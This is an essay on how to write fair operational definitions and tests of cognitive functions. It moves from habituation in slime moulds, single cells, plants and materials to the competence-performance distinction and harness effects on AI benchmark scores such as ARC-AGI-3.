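Rouleau and Levin ask for strict operational definitions but give no procedure for writing one. An assessor could work in five steps, which look like this for habituation:

1. *Name one function.* Habituation is narrow enough to test. "Cognition" as a whole isn't.
2. *Describe the pattern of inputs and outputs.* In habituation, a response becomes weaker or rarer as a stimulus repeats. Any measurable response will do. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* used contractions of the abdomen, in insects at a stage when they cannot feed, crawl or mate.
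3. *Remove every reference to a kind of system.* "Neuron" and "animal" are easy to spot, but "harmless" is not. Researchers often define habituation as a declining response to a harmless or irrelevant stimulus, and it is unclear what would be harmless to a piece of metal. The assessor can instead require that the stimulus does not damage the parts that produce the response, which she can check in metal as well as in a snail.
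4. *Add controls for look-alikes.* Hot motors, tired muscles, dulled sensors and running clocks can all make a response shrink. So can evolution. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, point out that in most experiments on "learning" in bacteria, the change took place over many generations. The definition should therefore require the change to happen within one individual.
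5. *Decide beforehand which results would count as failure.* The assessor writes down which response she will measure, how far it must fall, how long the rest will last and which individuals she will leave out. If she chooses these after seeing the data, almost anything can pass.

### The standard list for habituation

Researchers already have most of the material for such a definition. Two papers from 1966 and 1970 listed nine regularities in how animals habituate. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008), in *Habituation Revisited*, made small changes to the list and added a tenth. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, quote all ten and report that the list has remained relatively uncontroversial. In plainer words, it runs:

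1. *Decline.* Repeated stimulation reduces the response until it levels off, often exponentially. The response may grow briefly at the start.
2. *Spontaneous recovery.* If the stimulus stops for a while, the response returns at least partly.
3. *Potentiation.* After several rounds of stimulation and recovery, the decline becomes faster or deeper.
4. *Frequency.* More frequent stimulation makes the decline faster or deeper. Recovery is also faster if the response had levelled off.
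5. *Intensity.* Weaker stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline, and very strong ones may produce none.
6. *Hidden accumulation.* Stimulation can go on having effects after the response has levelled off, for example by delaying recovery.
7. *Stimulus specificity.* The decline does not carry over fully to a different stimulus of the same sense.
8. *Dishabituation.* A different stimulus brings back the response to the original one.
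9. *Habituation of dishabituation.* With repetition, the different stimulus brings back less and less.
10. *Long-term habituation.* Some effects last for hours, days or weeks.

The list doesn't mention neurons, although the evidence for it came from animals. One of the typical responses it was based on was a leg movement in cats whose spinal cords had been disconnected from their brains, so even the original version didn't depend on a whole brain. *Learning in Plants* applies a shorter version of the list to plants and keeps the requirement to rule out sensory adaptation and motor fatigue.

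Each item can be turned into a prediction that might fail. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* does this for the theory that animals also habituate to rewards. If the theory is right, an animal that can earn a reward every 10 seconds should slow down more within a session than one that can earn it every 100 seconds.

### How specificity and dishabituation exclude fatigue

The hot-motor robot shows surprisingly many of the features on this list. Its withdrawals decline, more quickly with faster tapping, and recover as the motor cools. Heat may also keep building up after the withdrawals have reached their smallest size, which would delay recovery. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* treats reversibility as the condition that distinguishes habituation from fatigue, but that condition seems too weak, since tired muscles also recover with rest.

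Stimulus specificity is a better test. Once the snail has nearly stopped withdrawing from taps, the experimenter strokes it with a brush. If it withdraws fully, its muscles can't be exhausted. The robot's hot motor would pull weakly no matter what touched the robot. The new stimulus should belong to the same sense, because a full response to a flash of light would rule out exhausted muscles but not dulled touch sensors. Even a brush may not be enough, because taps and strokes could act on different sensors, with only the ones that detect taps having dulled.

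To test for dishabituation, the experimenter flashes a light and then taps the snail again. A flash does not cool a motor or refresh a dulled touch sensor, so if the withdrawal returns, the snail was able to respond all along and something had been suppressing the response. But the flash might have made the snail more reactive to everything, so a snail that has never been tapped should get the flash as well.

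*Temporally specific engagement of distinct neuronal circuits regulating olfactory habituation in Drosophila* reports that fruit flies avoided an odour less after four minutes of exposure to it. A single 45-volt shock to the feet restored their avoidance to its original level, as did three seconds of vigorous shaking. In the control, neither treatment changed how flies new to the odour responded to it. This control is a little weaker if those flies already avoided the odour as strongly as the test could register, because a general increase in avoidance would then not show up.

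Controls can exclude only the look-alikes that somebody has thought of. For example, an engineer could wire the hot-motor robot so that a flash switches on a cooling fan, and the robot would then seem to dishabituate. A critic who suspects another look-alike has to say what it is and how to test for it.

### A calculation that has all ten characteristics

Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues show by simulation that a fairly simple model reproduces the whole list. In the model, a stimulus acts on many small elements. Each element is inactive, in a primary active state that drives the response, or in a secondary state in which the stimulus can't reactivate it. In their standard example, a stimulus moves 80% of the inactive elements into the primary state. At each following moment, 10% of the primary elements pass into the secondary state and 2% of the secondary ones become inactive again. Because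 this last step is slow, far fewer elements are inactive when a second stimulus arrives 32 moments later, and the response reaches only about half its earlier peak.

Long-term effects come from a learned link between the stimulus and its surroundings. When the system returns to the same surroundings, this link moves elements straight into the secondary state, so fewer are available when the stimulus arrives. A distracting stimulus speeds up both kinds of decay, so more elements return to the inactive state before the next stimulus, which produces dishabituation.

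Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues offer the model as an explanation of how animals habituate, and don't claim that their software habituates. But if an engineer ran the same calculation inside a robot snail, with real taps as input and real withdrawals as output, the robot should have all ten characteristics. An assessor who accepts the list would have to accept that this robot habituates. The simple counting robot would no longer qualify, even though the taps cause a lasting change in it, because its stored number never rises again and so its withdrawals never recover.

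### The slime mould

Boisseau and colleagues gave slime moulds (*Physarum polycephalum*) a short gel bridge to cross, with food at the far end. They excluded six that failed a practice crossing, which left 410. For five days, the bridge contained quinine for 140 of them, caffeine for 70 and neither for 200. Both substances repel slime moulds, but the doses were too low to harm them.

On the first day, the quinine group took two and a half hours to enter the bridge and another four to cross it. The control group needed about an hour for each. Over the next few days the quinine group came to cross twice as fast. On day six, some slime moulds that were used to quinine or caffeine met the other repellent instead. They behaved like slime moulds meeting it for the first time. After two days of plain bridges, the quinine group reacted to quinine as strongly as on day one. The caffeine group's reaction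 to caffeine had only partly returned.

The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Boisseau and colleagues recorded the time to enter the bridge, the time to cross it, and the size and shape of the extension that reached the food. Caffeine delayed entry by several hours but did not slow the crossing. An assessor who measured only crossing time would have found no reaction to caffeine, and so no reaction that could decline.

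Boisseau and colleagues conclude that the specificity of the effect rules out motor and sensory fatigue, and the review *Thoughts from the forest floor* agrees that it rules out fatigue and general sensory adaptation. It does seem to rule out general exhaustion, but the sensors for one particular substance could still have changed. Boisseau and colleagues think the change probably occurs in the primary sensors, and suggest that the receptors for quinine may become fewer or harder to activate. A reader could reasonably call that sensory adaptation. A dishabituation test would help settle the question, but the team does not report one.

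Later work makes this test more important. Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, looked for the mechanism. CNRS, the French research organisation behind the work, says in its announcement, *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them*, that the memory may be the repellent itself, which the slime mould absorbs. Perhaps a slime mould already full of quinine reacts less to further quinine, much as a wet sponge soaks up less water. This wouldn't automatically disqualify the slime mould, because if the definition names no kind of system, an absorbed chemical can store the effects of the past as legitimately as a synapse can. But an assessor would want to know whether the slime mould could still react strongly to quinine while the quinine was inside it.

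A second laboratory experiment reproduced the basic effect. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* repeated the quinine procedure and found habituation after four days. It proposes that the slime mould's network of tubes also matters for the memory, since the network changed from a branching tree to a mesh during training. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* still describes the mechanism as insufficiently explored.

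### Stentor

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in ponds and is just large enough to see without a microscope. It contracts when something jolts it, but stops contracting if the jolts continue.

Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023), in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, describe each cell as a two-state machine that switches at random, at a rate that depends on how hard and how far apart the taps are. This is a small problem for the progressive decrease in the standard list. If a cell has only two levels of responsiveness, its response drops in one step, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many cells. An assessor needs to say whether her definition applies to the individual or the group. If she required a gradual decline in each individual, she might exclude *Stentor* for a reason that has little to do with learning,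 and she would also have to check that each of her animals declines gradually.

In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, researchers placed 20 to 30 cells in a dish and used a device to tap it in two identical series, with a rest between them. A weaker response in the second series could be due to potentiation or to incomplete recovery from the first, so the researchers estimated recovery and potentiation separately for individual cells. They found that the two were not linked, and that potentiation depended on the frequency of the taps. This is good evidence for one of the less obvious characteristics on the list, though the researchers had not yet revised the preprint in response to reviewers.

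### Roots and a material that responds to hydrogen

Plant roots turn towards one electrode in an electric field. *Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis* reports that they stop responding during ten hours in a field of 1.5 volts per centimetre. After a 15-minute pause they still didn't respond, after 30 minutes they responded partly, and after an hour they had fully recovered. The paper calls this "spontaneous dishabituation", but on the standard list it is spontaneous recovery. Dishabituation would need a different stimulus to restore the response. The difference matters because only dishabituation helps to rule out a dulled sensor.

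The field was also continuous, while the standard list refers to repeated stimuli. An assessor who rejected the result for that reason would also have to reject the fruit-fly result, since the flies were exposed to the odour for four minutes. *Thoughts from the forest floor* allows "repeated or prolonged exposure". Either wording works if it applies to both flies and roots.

The closest case for a material with electrical memory is an "organismoid" that Purdue University researchers made in 2017. Neuroscience News reported that it mimicked some aspects of human thought. Its electrical resistance changes when it meets hydrogen, and the change shrinks with repeated exposure. This raises the sponge problem again, because the material takes up hydrogen and the shrinking response might only mean that there is less room for more. An assessor who raises this objection against the material should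 also raise it against the slime mould's response to quinine. In both cases, it would help to test whether an unrelated stimulus brings back the response without removing what the system has absorbed.

The table collects the results described so far. An empty cell doesn't mean that nobody has tested the characteristic.

| Characteristic | Fruit fly (odour) | Slime mould (quinine, caffeine) | Stentor (taps) | Purdue material (hydrogen) |
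|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | After 4 minutes | Quinine crossing time halves within 5 days | Yes, averaged over cells | Yes |
| Spontaneous recovery | | After 2 days, full for quinine and partial for caffeine | Yes | |
| Potentiation | | | Yes, and separate from recovery | |
| Frequency | | Not varied (once a day) | Switching depends on the time between taps | |
| Intensity | | | Switching depends on force | |
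| Hidden accumulation | | | | |
| Stimulus specificity | | Yes, in both directions | | |
| Dishabituation | One 45-volt shock or 3 seconds of shaking | No test reported | | |
| Habituation of dishabituation | | No test reported | | |
| Long-term habituation | | Caffeine effect still present after 2 days | | |

Slime moulds resemble animals in the decline, recovery and specificity of their responses, but no one has yet compared the two on dishabituation, where a difference would matter most. These results don't support Rouleau and Levin's stronger claim that learning in animals and slime moulds is "quantitatively indistinguishable".

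### Associative learning and unpaired controls

Associative learning is a change in the response to one stimulus because it has occurred together with another. In the familiar example, Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that preceded food. The main effect that can be mistaken for associative learning is a general change in responsiveness. An animal that has had several shocks may flinch at a light even if light and shock never came together. To rule this out, experimenters compare the paired group with an unpaired group, which gets just as many lights and shocks but at separate times. Only a difference between the groups shows that the pairing mattered.

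*Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* describes a typical procedure. About 20 insect larvae spend two and a half minutes on a dish of quinine with an odour present, then two and a half minutes on a plain dish without the odour. They go through this cycle three times. In unpaired training, the odour is present on the plain dish instead. The researchers then let the larvae choose between the odour's side of a dish and the other side. The preference score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the number of larvae on the odour's side minus the number on the other side, divided by the total. In half of the repetitions, the researchers reverse the order of training. The definition behind this procedure requires two inputs and a measurable response, but it isn't limited to larvae.

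Gagliano and colleagues (2016) applied a definition of this kind to peas in *Learning by Association in Plants*. They trained seedlings in Y-shaped mazes, where wind from a fan came before light. For some seedlings the wind and light came from the same arm, and for others from opposite arms. When tested with the fan without the light, trained seedlings were influenced by the fan in which arm they grew into, but untrained ones were not. Using both arrangements was a sensible control, because a plant that simply grows towards wind would do well in only one.

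Markel (2020), in *Lack of Evidence for Associative Learning in Pea Plants*, repeated the experiment with more seedlings and a fully blinded analysis and did not find the effect. The evidence for learning in peas is therefore poor, and an assessor should ask for a successful repeat before she records a pass. But the result doesn't show that plants cannot learn associations, and it is no reason to change the definition.

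She should be equally strict with animals. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* tried older methods that paired light with shock, and then some new pairings. In one test, 18 worms received weak ultraviolet light followed by shock over five blocks of training. Their responses to the light changed by an average of −0.07 per block (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.08), so there was no sign of learning. Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025), in *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, exposed roundworms to an odour without food. In some trials the worms later avoided the odour strongly, and in others it attracted them more than before. "Not shown under these conditions" is the right entry for the flatworms as well as for peas, even though flatworms have neurons and peas do not.

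The dispute over learning in single cells is old. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Single cell learning seems to be real* (2020) describes how researchers came to accept that single cells habituate but not that they learn associations. They dismissed Beatrice Gelber's conditioning experiments on *Paramecium* as impossible to reproduce or open to better explanations, and the abstract calls for those criticisms to be re-examined. Refractor has since reported on a 2026 preprint by Samuel Gershman and others, who think Stentor may also learn associations. Gershman told the magazine that individual cells may carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms". Habituation makes this hard to test in Stentor, because repeated taps change its responses whether or not anything accompanies them. The claim therefore depends heavily on the comparison with cells given unpaired stimuli, and on whether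 other laboratories get the same result.

Electronic devices raise the same issue in a simpler form. In *Mimicking Pavlovian Conditioning with WSe2 Phototransistors*, voltage spikes stand for food, light pulses stand for a bell, and any current above 150 nanoamperes counts as salivation. If each spike leaves some charge behind, then after enough spikes the light alone might push the current past the threshold, even if light and spikes had never come together. *Gate Metal‐Driven Sensing and Memory Bifunctionality in Intrinsically Stretchable Organic Electrochemical Transistors* compares the "bell" alone, the "food" alone and the two together. This can show that both inputs contribute, but showing that their timing matters requires an unpaired condition, in which both are given at separate times. Other devices could probably pass that test. *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic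 Devices and Applications* describes a design in which a connection gets stronger when two pulses arrive close together, so widely separated pulses should have little effect.

### Definitions that are too loose

Suppose someone defines memory as any present state that depends on past input. By that definition, a bent paperclip has a memory of being bent. One could conclude either that the definition must be wrong or that memory is much more common than people thought.

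A silly-sounding result doesn't show whether the definition is too loose or the function is common, since associative learning in single cells also sounded wrong to most researchers. It is better to look for further tests on which the unexpected case and the ordinary cases might differ. If the hot-motor robot and the snail both meet the first definition but respond differently to the brush, the definition is too loose for predicting what happens next and needs another condition. If two systems match on every further test that anyone can justify, the only remaining objection is to the kind of system, and the assessor should accept that the function is common.

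For example, bending a copper wire back and forth hardens it, so the same force bends it less each time. Heating it in a flame makes it soft again, which looks a bit like dishabituation. But the wire doesn't soften when left alone at room temperature, and waiting longer between bends doesn't help. It therefore fails the test for spontaneous recovery, as would a snail that never recovered. The wire still fits the loose definition of memory, which isn't a mistake as long as nobody concludes that it can do other things people associate with memory. Such conclusions are harder to prevent with a loaded word like "sentience", which researchers redefined for neurons in a dish.

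### Definitions that are too tight

The opposite mistake is to copy a familiar case into the definition. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, defines cognition as the process by which "an organism" acquires, transforms, stores and uses information to regulate its behaviour. She restricts cognition proper to living systems and labels memory materials "proto-cognition". If "an organism" is changed to "a system", some of those materials may qualify. She excludes them because they do not maintain themselves, which is close to the enactivists' reason, so the definition should require self-maintenance and leave out the word "organism".

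A definition that names no kind of system can still be too narrow if it requires a particular mechanism. Drugs that block protein production tend to hinder the formation of lasting memories in animals, but *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) found that two such drugs made Stentor habituate faster. A definition that required such drugs to hinder memory would exclude Stentor because of its chemistry, even though its behaviour fits the pattern of habituation. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes the cell's molecular machinery as like that of neurons, so even a close resemblance in mechanism does not guarantee that a drug will have the same effect.

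A definition can also be too narrow because it requires a purpose. *Habituation as optimal filtering* explains habituation as a way of telling real threats from mere disturbance. The plant *Mimosa* folds its leaflets when touched, but folding them reduces photosynthesis, so the plant benefits from reopening them in steady rain. This plausibly explains why organisms habituate, but making it part of the definition would exclude any system with nothing to lose, including a robot that had all ten characteristics of habituation.

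### Whether graded criteria help

An assessor could avoid a sharp boundary by reporting how many of the ten characteristics a system has. *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* gives some support for looking beyond a yes-or-no answer. It describes a simple decline in response as insufficient to cover what biological systems do, and lists several other hallmarks, such as potentiation and sensitivity to frequency.

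But a simple count would be misleading, because it would give every characteristic equal weight when some are more informative than others. The hot-motor robot shows decline, recovery, hidden accumulation and at least the first half of the frequency effect. The quinine slime moulds showed decline, recovery and specificity. The robot would score at least as high, even though specificity is the only result in either list that is evidence against fatigue.

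It would be better to require a few of the ten characteristics and grade the rest. Decline and recovery are part of the pattern, so every system must show them. Every system also needs results that rule out output fatigue and reduced sensor sensitivity. Tests of specificity and dishabituation usually provide these, but measuring the sensors directly could also serve. Potentiation, hidden accumulation and the others then describe what kind of habituation the system has. Demanding all ten from a gel but only three from a rat would hold the gel to an inflated standard.

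On these terms, experiments have shown that the slime mould's response declines and recovers, and that general fatigue does not explain the decline, but they have not ruled out a change in its quinine sensors. An experimenter could test for that by letting a slime mould habituate to quinine, disturbing it with something unrelated, such as a burst of light or vibration, and timing its next crossing. If it slowed again, and the same disturbance had no effect on slime moulds new to quinine, the result would rule out a sensor change and meet the last requirement.

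## Giving each system a fair chance to show an ability

Even when a definition specifies which results count for and against a function, a system that has the function can still fail the test. For years, dogs failed a test that looks simple. An experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows the dog the empty container. The dog should look behind the screen, but dogs often don't. Early researchers concluded that dogs lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight.

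Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that dogs did poorly because the container distracts them, so they follow it instead of the treat. Corsin Müller and colleagues reported in 2014 that such a container makes dogs do worse even on the easier task in which they see the treat reach its hiding place. Other researchers have since measured object permanence in several independent ways, and their results suggest that dogs have it.

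A person and a dog can watch the same events in this test and still face different tasks. If the container attracts only the dog, the dog has to resist it and the person doesn't.

### Competence and performance

Competence is the capacity a system has, and performance is what it shows on a particular test under particular conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. English speakers occasionally say "swimmed", and most get lost in a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another. They still know English grammar but have run short of attention or working memory. Someone who speaks only English, by contrast, can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because she doesn't know the language.

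Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compared people with machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence. He recommends species-fair comparisons, which allow for each system's own constraints so that its success or failure doesn't depend on them. He takes research on infants as a model. Babies have poor control of their hands, so dropping their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall doesn't necessarily show that they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them.

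Allowing for constraints can also confirm that two systems differ in ability. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. So researchers taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

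People and machines can face different constraints even when they look at the same photograph. Human vision is sharp and colourful only near the centre of the gaze, while a program may receive every part of the image equally sharp. The program may also have to choose its answer from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say anything. Firestone suggests three ways to deal with such differences. An experimenter can put human limits on the machine, for example by blurring the edges of the picture, or put the machine's limits on people, for example by making them choose from its list of labels. She can also give each a version of the task that suits it, as the infant researchers did. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) similarly argue in *Just aware enough* that crows, which are very social, and octopuses, which are mostly solitary, need different tests, though both may turn out to be similarly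 responsive to whatever matters in their own surroundings.

### What it means to be able to do something

To test for a competence, an assessor needs to know when to expect it to show. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose an answer for machine-learning models. Roughly, a model has a capability if, under suitable background conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks, and their account does not depend on whether models are agents.

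The condition about trying is needed because a system that isn't doing the task gives little evidence about whether it could. Someone who can swim still has that ability while sitting on the beach. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body and watches whether the animal uses a mirror to find and remove it. Millière and Rathkopf note that an animal may fail because it doesn't want to remove the mark. A commercial chatbot may fail because a filter blocks an answer that the underlying model would have given.

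The practice crossing in Boisseau and colleagues' experiment was a similar check, though it would be a stretch to say that a slime mould tries. A slime mould that doesn't cross the bridge can't show whether quinine slows it less than before.

The background conditions are harder to specify. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core, which takes a list of tokens (chunks of text) and gives a score to every possible next token. Other software cuts the text into tokens and chooses an output from the scores. They treat this software as part of the background conditions, not part of the model, and mention that a non-standard way of cutting up the text can improve performance.

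The software around a language model often turns common numbers such as 99 and 100 into single tokens, which makes it hard for the model to add 100100100 and 999999. Voudouris and colleagues report that models did much better at arithmetic once researchers had reduced this problem. But if an assessor treats all the surrounding software as only a background condition, a model connected to a calculator might count as good at arithmetic too. The assessor therefore needs some way to decide which conditions are suitable.

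### Three auxiliary factors in language models

An auxiliary factor is anything outside the tested capacity that makes a capable system fail. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers readily question whether a model's success shows competence but seldom whether its failure shows a lack of it. They identify three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. Their examples involve models from 2025 and earlier, but newer models can fail for the same reasons.

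The most familiar factor is a task demand, something the test requires besides the ability in question. Hu and Frank (2024) measured language models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They showed a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better. Without asking a question, they also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, counting it as a success if the grammatical one was more probable. Across models of different sizes, the second method gave different and often better results. Hu and Frank concluded that the question adds a demand, since a model must make explicit judgments about grammar to answer it. Many young children likewise speak correctly long before they can say which of two sentences is wrong.

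Demands can also differ between the groups in a comparison. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested whether people and models could make a verb agree with its subject across nested clauses, as in "The boy that the dogs that the girl feeds chase runs." People did better, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no introduction to the task. When Lampinen (2023) repeated the comparison with a few examples before each test sentence, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

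The examples may have taught the models the grammar instead of just showing them the task, but the practice may also have taught people something. The original result therefore doesn't show that the models lacked an ability that people had.

The second factor is a limit on how much computation a model can do during the test. A student may be unable to do a sum in her head but solve it at once with pen and paper. Theoretical work shows that the usual kind of language model can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. Each intermediate step it writes down extends what it can do. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that models did better on hard mathematics and science questions when they could write more before answering.

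Geiping and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in a model that repeats an internal calculation without writing anything. In one item, someone putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

Not every such limit is auxiliary, though, because speed may be part of the function. Many mental functions depend on responding in time, as Cao pointed out about neurons. A robot that needs a minute to calculate where a ball will land can't catch it, though the robot may be good at physics.

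The third factor is interference between mechanisms. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other get in the way. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but it had also memorised answers, and these interfered with its results on new sums until further training removed them. This factor is the hardest to detect from outside, because a network whose general method is disrupted by memorised answers may give the same answers as a network with no general method. Millière and Rathkopf therefore recommend examining a model's inner workings to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused its failure.

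### When an excuse is good enough

If a defender can explain away every failure, failures no longer count as evidence that an ability is missing. Animal psychologists have dealt with a version of this worry for decades. Euan Macphail proposed, as a null hypothesis, that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* reviews many complex tasks and traces several apparent differences to the conditions of testing. In matching tasks, for example, results depended on how many times an animal had to respond to the sample and how many different stimuli it had trained with. A sceptic could reply that no two experiments are identical, so a defender can always find some difference in conditions to blame for a failure.

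But pointing out a difference in conditions isn't enough. Someone who blames a failure on an auxiliary demand should have to show two things:

1. The demand is conceptually separate from the function, so that one can describe the function fully without mentioning it.
2. Removing the demand restores success, and does so without supplying the answer.

The dog's excuse meets both conditions, because object permanence can be defined without mentioning containers and dogs succeed on other tests of it. The excuse about grammar questions also meets both, since reading off a model's probabilities doesn't give it any information about which sentence is correct. The excuse about Nim's vocal tract meets the first condition but not the second, because Nim still didn't learn the grammar when he could use his hands.

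To check whether help supplies the answer, an assessor can give the same help to a system that lacks the ability. Suppose she paints an arrow on the correct path through a maze. A rat that follows arrows will reach the food even if it has never seen the maze, so success with the arrow doesn't show that a rat has learned the route. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes help that didn't carry over to another game. The model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with software that people had built by hand for one known game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score probably owed a lot to what those people knew about the game.

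*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a more formal way to remove a demand, for models that process images as well as text. The experimenter lists a task's prerequisites and measures the model's probability of success under three conditions: with no help ("natural capability"), when given correct prerequisites ("intrinsic capability"), and when given false ones ("resilience capability").

Suppose a model has to work out from a bar chart how much a company's sales grew, and it succeeds 40% of the time without help, 90% when the experimenter tells it the height of each bar, and 10% when she gives it false heights. In that case, the model can do the arithmetic, and most of its failures without help come from misreading the chart. If false heights had helped as much as true ones, the help would have worked in some other way, perhaps by showing the model which numbers to use.

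The same figures show why the function being tested has to be specified first. Telling the model the heights is a fair way to test its arithmetic, but it would give away the answer in a test of chart reading. The method also covers only prerequisites that somebody thought to list.

Often nobody has yet tried removing the suspected demand. The right entry is then "not shown under these conditions", as it was for the flatworms that did not learn to associate light with shock. If experimenters remove one plausible demand after another and the system still fails, each failure strengthens the case that it lacks the ability.

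### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, scores players on whether they finish and on how many actions they need compared with people.

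A language model can't play a game without other software. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the term "harness" for the code that wraps around a model and controls its use. Among other things, the harness determines how much of its own earlier work the model receives at each move.

This had already caused a dispute in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model still had a list of its moves with brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and using "compaction", which summarises old material instead of dropping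 it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize later tested Astra both ways itself.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

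| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from two different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Since ARC Prize reports a single run, gaps of a point or two within a column probably mean little, but the gap between the columns is much too large to dismiss as noise.

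The fair score depends on which function is being tested. Suppose it is learning to play an unfamiliar game. The Standard harness also requires the player to write down everything it will need later, because the rest of its reasoning will be gone. That is separate from learning a game, and people learn games without doing it. Removing this requirement raises the score by 45 points at high effort. The adapter that removes it doesn't seem to supply the answer, since it only preserves or summarises what the model has already received and worked out, so a program that pressed buttons at random would gain nothing from it.

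Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. In the 167 cases that both harnesses solved, counting each game at each effort setting as a separate case, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The 99.9% score is therefore the fairer one for this function.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction during the July dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that all customers can use. The adapter's features are general settings of this kind.

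TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. The 62.7% score also came from an assembled system, since the model was running in the Standard harness. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the two harnesses are sets of background conditions for the same model, and the question is which conditions suit the ability being tested.

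The lower score, 62.7%, shows how Astra compares with other models when they all have the same minimal interface. TNW is right that Astra's 99.9% should not be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness on the same kind of non-public games. The proper comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. But even a shared interface may suit some models better than others. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of connection that lacked features its competitor Claude already had. Chollet acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepted this if the settings and cost are clear.

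Comparisons with people need the same care. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, because it beat the human baseline for actions on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize aims to put people and AI through exactly the same procedure, but human players keep their thoughts between moves, so on this point the adapter is closer to the conditions people had. An experimenter could also follow Firestone's second suggestion and put the machine's limit on people, by having a new person make each move after reading only the notes that earlier players had left. A sharp fall in scores would be further evidence that the Standard harness tests note-taking as well as learning.

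ARC Prize also tried a third harness, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. Astra built map readers and search tools for particular games. Human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Astra wrote the tools itself, so no one else supplied the answer. But if the function being tested is planning without aids, a search program does part of the planning, and the model can't get all the credit for the program's success.

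### Writing out every move of a puzzle

An older dispute is harder to decide. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had to list every move. They solved short stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero on tall ones, and the researchers took this as a sign that such models' reasoning has a basic limit.

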